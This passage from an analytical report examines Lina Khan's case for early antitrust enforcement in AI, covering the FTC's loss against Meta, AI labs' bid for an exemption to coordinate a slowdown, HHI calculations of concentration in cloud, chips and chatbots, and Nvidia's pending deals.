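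The FTC had sued under a provision for stopping violations that are under way or about to happen, so Boasberg required proof that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial. He did not rule out that it had held one earlier. The agency defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, chiefly Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Boasberg found that people now spent most of their time on Facebook and Instagram watching videos from strangers, and that they readily switched to TikTok and YouTube for similar videos. Once he counted those rivals, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

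The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it was still pressing the court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta told the court in August that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent in Instagram's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others have asked the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to leave the ruling in place, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

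Khan's critics can argue that TikTok brought Meta the competition the FTC was trying to restore, and did so faster. Her supporters can reply that the verdict came thirteen years after the Instagram deal, and that if Meta did have a monopoly for part of that time, nobody got a remedy for it. The ruling supports her view that enforcement comes late, but it counts against the idea that a market stays closed once it has tipped.

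### Can enforcers predict which markets will close?

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compares early enforcement with the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He argues that digital markets often change leaders suddenly. Nokia's Symbian system ran 37 percent of the world's smartphones in early 2009 but 4 percent five years later, after the arrival of Apple's iPhone and Google's Android. An enforcer who acted on market shares in 2009 would have gone after the wrong company. But Apple and Google were already large when they displaced Nokia, and they have controlled phone software ever since, so the example also shows that a market can change leaders once and then stay with the new ones.

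Barnett also warns that enforcement could deter investment. By his count, twelve large technology companies invested in 648 AI firms between July 2019 and December 2025. The total is too high because it counts firms with several of these investors, such as Anthropic, more than once, but the sums were large. He thinks restricting these companies would slow the industry's growth because they have the most money and the strongest reasons to build it. ICLE's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a post from a law and economics research group, adds that the big technology companies may be the rivals best able to constrain today's leading AI developers.

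There is little evidence that early scrutiny deters investment. Microsoft joined a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2024, while the FTC was studying their partnership. But a study threatens companies much less than a lawsuit does, and nobody can count the deals that companies never proposed.

Some critics object more to rules set in advance than to early lawsuits. The Daily Economy's *Regulating Yesterday’s Market* reports that Gail Slater, as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said such rules can limit "the direction of innovation across the entire industry". A mistaken rule would affect every company in the industry, not just the one being sued.

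In *Too little, too late* (September 2026), Bill Baer, who once held Slater's post, and Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, reply that after-the-fact enforcement is too slow for technology markets. The long case against Meta fits their complaint. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) also expect advance rules to work better than later enforcement, and think important parts of AI are already stable enough to regulate.

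A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Let p be the probability that a market will tip if the government does nothing, H the harm that early action would then prevent, and C the cost of acting when there was no need. If the intervention works, acting early is worthwhile when

p · H > (1 − p) · C.

If H is four times C, the government should act whenever p is above 20 percent. Khan claims that late remedies achieve little, which would make H large. Barnett thinks p is small and C is large. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and courts do not weigh them this way. Davila required a probability above 50 percent no matter how great the harm, so an agency that waits for that much proof will sometimes allow a merger it would have been better to block.

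### The tools she names

Khan usually starts with existing laws. She says AI is not exempt from them, and her FTC used merger law against Nvidia and Meta. In 2023 the agency and the Justice Department adopted merger guidelines that pay more attention to potential competitors. Trump administration officials say they intend to keep the guidelines, according to City Journal.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", which can include conduct that the other antitrust statutes do not reach. In 2022 Khan's FTC issued a statement that interpreted the ban broadly and rejected the consumer welfare standard. City Journal notes that the agency then brought few cases, if any, that relied on this interpretation alone, so courts have barely tested it.

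Khan also wants limits on interlocking directorates, in which one person serves as a director or officer of two competing companies. The Clayton Act already forbids this. Khan told Krugman that the FTC had looked into AI partnerships partly because of this concern, and she asked whether investments could give dominant firms control over their partners' strategic decisions. The ban does not cover an investor that has influence but no board seat, so it may not apply to stakes like Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic.

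She favors equal-access rules, such as common carriage, for layers that have already become bottlenecks. When a company has broken the law, she wants simple remedies that stop it from keeping the data and scale it gained illegally. She would also put some personal data, such as health and location records, off limits for training models.

The FTC probably could not require equal access on its own. In 2024 it banned most noncompete agreements, which keep employees from joining a rival, but four months later a federal court in Texas struck down the ban, ruling that the agency lacked the authority to issue it. An equal-access rule for cloud computing would face the same objection unless Congress passed it.

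Khan asked for legislation in October 2026, days after AI executives had signed a voluntary "constitution" at the White House. She said that self-regulation had already failed with social media and that Congress had long regulated risky technologies such as railroads, drugs and nuclear power, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

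Khan told Krugman there was a serious risk that the biggest companies would use their access to the White House to win rules that favored them. When officials act early, they have less evidence to go on and therefore more discretion, which gives those companies more to gain from influencing them.

### The request to slow down together

In early September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission so that competing AI companies could coordinate a slower pace of development. AI companies took the idea to Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an exemption to defense legislation.

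Andrew Ferguson, Khan's successor at the FTC, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A lawsuit filed that month claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had already agreed to slow down, at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

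The safety argument for coordination is that a developer that pauses alone loses its lead while the technology advances anyway, perhaps in less careful hands. Each company therefore has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer to stop. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why antitrust law makes an agreement risky. When competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the deal without hearing any justification for it. Even if a court did hear one, safety might not count. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

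If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but so is the likely effect. If the companies commit to stop when a model fails a danger test, notify one another and punish defectors, the pause is more likely to hold, but those terms would prove that they had an agreement. Felstead proposes a narrow exemption with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. In an earlier Lawfare article, he suggested copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Others doubt that companies need any exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

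Khan has suggested another way to deal with such races. On September 13 she wrote on X that enforcers could use the ban on unfair methods of competition against AI developers who behave dangerously while knowing that their conduct "may compel rivals to do the same". Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, reports that she cited *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court case.

Keppel sold penny candy to children in packages that worked as a lottery. In one assortment, a few of the 120 pieces had a penny hidden in the wrapper, so a lucky child got the candy free. Competitors who thought it wrong to teach children to gamble lost sales unless they did the same. The practice broke no other antitrust law, but the Court let the FTC stop it because it pressured rivals to adopt something "they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

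An AI company that skips safety tests to release a model sooner puts similar pressure on its rivals. If the FTC ordered it to stop, the others could keep testing without falling behind or needing an agreement among themselves. The comparison is weaker when the danger comes from the speed of progress, since a company can advance quickly without doing anything its rivals consider wrong. The FTC would also have to decide which practices are too dangerous, and it could do little about developers in China. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. In October, Khan urged people to take reports of its current AI investigations "with a huge grain of salt" because its chair defers to President Trump.

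Khan does not appear to have taken a public position on the exemption request. In her post, she warned that talk of "new legal regimes" should not distract from existing law. In April 2024, more than two years before the companies asked for an exemption, she said there was "no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion", according to Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner who served with her, said the request seemed to be a call for "a cartel of billionaire AI companies".

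Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Khan also wants Congress to legislate on AI, though she has not said whether such a law should control the pace of development.

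## Is the AI market as concentrated as she says?

Khan's case for acting early is weaker if AI markets are already competitive. She warns that a few companies control what AI developers need, which is largely true of chips but less true of cloud computing. How concentrated the market for models is depends on whose use one counts.

### An index for the cloud

Antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of all firms in a market:

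HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms much more weight than small ones. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, which is about the score of five or six equal firms.

Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives worldwide shares from the research firm Synergy for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26 percent, Microsoft 19, Google 16, Oracle and Alibaba 4 each, SpaceX 3, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2 each. The squares are

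676 + 361 + 256 + 16 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 1,346.

A dozen companies with about 1 percent each add only 12 points, so the total is about 1,360, well below the 1,800 mark.

The agencies also use the index to screen mergers. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, and the agencies presume harm if it rises by more than 100 points and ends up above 1,800. If Microsoft and Google merged their cloud businesses, the index would rise by 2 × 19 × 16 = 608 points to nearly 2,000, and the presumption would apply. It would not apply if Google bought Oracle's cloud business, because the index would rise by 128 points but stay below 1,500.

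These results depend on how one defines the market. Synergy counts many kinds of cloud service and includes Chinese providers that few American start-ups would use. A developer that needs a very large block of AI chips may have fewer choices. If only Amazon, Microsoft and Google could supply it, their shares of that smaller market would be about 43, 31 and 26 percent, and the index would be close to 3,500. CoreWeave and similar companies also rent out AI chips, so the index for such a developer is probably lower than 3,500, though still above 1,360.

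### From models to chip factories

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same index to the whole supply chain and finds that concentration rises steeply from AI models to the machines and materials used to make chips.

| Market | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage on the OpenRouter platform | 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
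| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | 86% | None given |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |

Akimitsu's cloud figure of 1,410 is the sum of the squares of the three largest market shares in late 2025, which were 29, 20 and 13 percent. The same calculation for late 2026 gives 1,293. The cloud market therefore became slightly less concentrated while spending grew by 55 percent over the year.

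The table's figures for accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, bear most directly on Khan's claim about Nvidia. Akimitsu gives no index for this market, but Nvidia's 86 percent share puts it between 7,396 points (86²) and 7,592, the total if a single rival held the rest. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an early 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors, a narrower category that excludes custom chips such as Google's. On either figure, Khan has good grounds for calling Nvidia a gatekeeper.

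Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the least concentrated layers, while antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated ones because foreign companies or governments control them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, and no American court can create a second maker. But his index leaves out the accelerator market, which is highly concentrated and within the reach of antitrust law. Nvidia is an American company, and the FTC has already sued to stop one of its mergers. Leaving this market out makes his conclusion look stronger than it is.

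His paper also explains how a dominant supplier can do harm. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ percent. China produces about 99 percent of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in chips, but gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely change it. The danger is that China might stop selling gallium, as it did to the United States in 2024. Accelerators, however, are a large part of the cost of AI computing. If they make up half of it, a 20 percent rise in their price makes computing 10 percent more expensive. Nvidia could therefore hurt a developer by charging more as well as by making it wait.

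### Which users count?

Akimitsu's figure for models covers only OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and developers who buy access from the companies themselves. He acknowledges that it is not a complete count. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers are probably more willing than most to try different suppliers.

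Direct use is much more concentrated. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) ranks seven assistants by web visits in October, using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. ChatGPT had 56.6 percent of visits, Google's Gemini had 24.7 and Anthropic's Claude had 11.7. DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot shared the rest. The HHI is about 3,970, more than three times the OpenRouter figure. The HHI for US visits alone is about 4,460.

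Web visits are an imperfect measure. Momentic's list omits Meta AI, which people use inside Meta's own apps, and Chinese assistants such as Doubao, and it does not count Gemini's use in Android apps. Fortune (2026) reported early in the year that ChatGPT had 45.3 percent of mobile app use, Gemini 25.2 and Grok 15.2. Those three shares alone produce an index of about 2,900, which is lower than the web figure but still well above 1,800.

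The trend favors Khan's critics. In May 2025 ChatGPT had 79 percent of visits to the seven sites, and the index was about 6,350. The index has since fallen by more than a third, although ChatGPT recovered some of its share after May 2026.

### What the index cannot show

An HHI calculation treats every company as independent, which is a poor assumption in AI. Google makes Gemini and also owns part of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Counting Gemini and Claude as one business would add 578 points (2 × 24.7 × 11.7) to the index for web visits, bringing it to about 4,550. That overstates concentration, because Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carry no votes, but treating the two as unconnected rivals understates it.

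The index also doesn't measure dependence between layers. Ten model developers with equal market shares would score 1,000 even if all of them bought their chips from Nvidia and rented their computing from the same cloud company. Anthropic now appears in Synergy's cloud ranking as a competitor of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, yet it rents computing from them. Khan's argument is mainly about such dependence, so a low score for models does little to refute it.

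A high score does not prove market power either. A company may have a large share because its product is better, and it may be unable to raise prices without losing customers. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's advice to ask, market by market, why concentration rose.

Korinek and Vipra report that ChatGPT had 39 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and that Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, had another 30 percent. Yet OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 18 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. A company with secure market power would have had little reason to set its prices so low.

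Khan's Amazon article suggests that investors may accept thin margins now because they expect the companies to dominate later, a less reassuring explanation. Korinek and Vipra mention signs that some developers were selling below cost, but warn that this is hard to establish in a new industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand.

### Entrants and the cost of scale

In April 2025 a witness from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee that AI markets were healthy. According to *Antitrust and AI*, ITIF's summary of the testimony, the young companies OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models and compete with other start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, as well as with Google, Meta and X. New cloud companies such as CoreWeave have entered the market. Nvidia overtook the companies that had dominated chips for personal computers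 and phones, and its success has attracted challengers.

The witness also said competition might increase over time because each new technology produces another large company that can afford to compete in the next one. Microsoft and Intel had few such rivals in the 1990s, whereas Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion on capital projects, mostly for AI. On this view, the cloud partnerships give start-ups funding from investors willing to wait for returns, and a cloud company that mistreated developers would lose them to a competitor.

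The cloud figures since then support the claim about entry. CoreWeave, SpaceX and Anthropic together had 7 percent of the market in late 2026, though Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. The argument is weaker for models, because all four start-ups it cites as independent challengers had taken money from large technology companies by 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra. It is weakest for chips, where Nvidia still has most of the market despite its challengers.

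Korinek and Vipra argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several can, because training a model costs a great deal while answering one more request costs little. If training costs $1 billion and customers make 100 billion requests that each cost one cent to answer, one developer can serve them all for two cents a request. If two developers split the market, each must train a model, and the average cost rises to three cents. The larger developer can undercut the smaller one without breaking the law, so antitrust suits against misconduct would not prevent the market from tipping toward one company.

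The size of this advantage depends on how quickly the market grows relative to training costs. With ten times as many requests and the same training cost, one developer could serve them for 1.1 cents each and two developers for 1.2 cents. Customers might pay the extra tenth of a cent to have a choice. But if training costs also rose tenfold, the gap would be as large as it was originally.

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of all other models. A year later, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. When users compared answers from pairs of models, the top-ranked model beat the second-ranked only about 52 percent of the time and the fifth-ranked about 57 percent. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

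The market has not tipped to one company since then, and ChatGPT's falling share is further evidence against an early tip. But the number of large competitors has hardly changed. The three most visited assistants had 94 percent of visits in February 2025 and 93 percent in October 2026, although Claude had replaced DeepSeek among them. Scale may still limit the market to a few developers. Some start-ups also gave up their independence. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid $650 million for a license, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI.

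### DeepSeek and the Chinese models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. The company said the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and chip purchases. In an essay the following month, *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, Khan took this as a sign that protected incumbents had grown complacent. She pointed out that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but left it to younger companies to realize its potential. Her critics saw DeepSeek's success as proof that a newcomer could still enter the market.

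There is little evidence that American developers were complacent before DeepSeek's release. All five leading models that Korinek and Vipra listed in September 2024 had been released or updated within the previous three months. Export controls also limited DeepSeek's supply of chips, which gave it a reason to economize unrelated to American antitrust policy. Khan's point about the transformer is stronger, and Korinek and Vipra also write that the rise of language models caught Google by surprise.

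DeepSeek is limited evidence for the critics' reading because it belonged to a hedge fund that had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips, so it did not have to rent computing from a company that sold competing models. An American start-up without such an owner would face the dependence that worries Khan.

Events since then suggest that entry is easier in some parts of the market than in others. DeepSeek's share of chatbot visits fell from 12.1 percent in February 2025 to 3.5 percent in October 2026. Chinese companies have done far better among developers. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter activity in July 2026, compared with 33 percent for American models. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, while most people keep using the assistant they know.

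Open-weight models therefore put pressure on the price of access to AI, which helps the start-ups Khan wants to protect. They have done much less to weaken the largest companies' hold on consumers. They also shift some of the dependence abroad. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese organizations released 79 of 164 frontier models in 2025 and American ones released 68, so two countries produced about 90% of the models even though many firms compete.

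### Google as monopolist and challenger

Federal judge Amit Mehta weighed similar evidence about Google. In August 2024 he ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025 and let Google keep paying for default placement as long as the deals were not exclusive.

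Competition from AI was a major reason for Mehta's caution. He found that AI companies had more money and better technology to challenge Google than traditional search companies had in decades, except possibly Microsoft. The ITIF witness had predicted that Google would make this argument. But Mehta also barred exclusive deals for the Gemini app and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies. He wanted to keep Google from using its old tactics in the AI market, an aim close to Khan's.

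Since the ruling, Google has gained on the companies that were expected to threaten it. According to Momentic, ChatGPT received 8.1 times as many web visits as Gemini in August 2025 but 2.3 times as many in October 2026. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes Gemini's rise to distribution through Google's existing products, including Search, Android and its office software. Gemini has also improved, and visit counts don't show how much each cause contributed.

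This makes the fall in the HHI for chatbots harder to interpret. Much of that fall came from Google, which holds an unlawful monopoly in search, taking share from ChatGPT with Gemini. Users gained a serious alternative to ChatGPT, but if Gemini's success depends on Google's control of search and phones, it is also an example of the expansion from one layer into the next that Khan warns about. Control of distribution has not been enough to keep users, however, since Gemini's share has fallen from 28.6 percent in June 2026 to 24.7 percent.

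### Nvidia's deals

Nvidia is expanding beyond chips. It expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users, in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

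The HHI does not help in judging an Nvidia purchase of Hugging Face, because Hugging Face does not make chips and the merger would add nothing to the index for accelerators. The harm would come from foreclosure. Developers who download a model from Hugging Face also use its software to run it, and Nvidia could make that software work better on its own chips than on a rival's.

Nvidia's chief executive promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that developers on the platform will remain free to choose their chips and cloud companies and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required". The promise rules out the crudest form of foreclosure, but it would be harder to tell whether rival chips received new features as quickly as Nvidia's. A promise in a blog post is also much weaker than the duty of equal treatment that Khan favors.

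The department is also examining Nvidia's deal with Groq, a direct competitor that designs AI chips. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives without buying the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that investigators want to know whether Nvidia chose this form to avoid a merger review. Even if Nvidia had bought Groq outright, the usual HHI screen might not have flagged the deal. With 86 percent of the market, Nvidia could buy a rival with half a percent and raise the index by only 86 points, less than the 100 that triggers the presumption. Such a rival might still be valuable to competition if it was likely to grow.

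The Hugging Face inquiry runs alongside a years-long investigation that began under President Biden and covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured chip buyers. French authorities are also investigating Nvidia. In November, Seyfferth (2026) described in *Semafor* three Justice Department cases that could involve Nvidia, one of them an antitrust case. Nvidia already holds a stake in Reflection AI, a developer of open models, and has been discussing a takeover or a larger investment.
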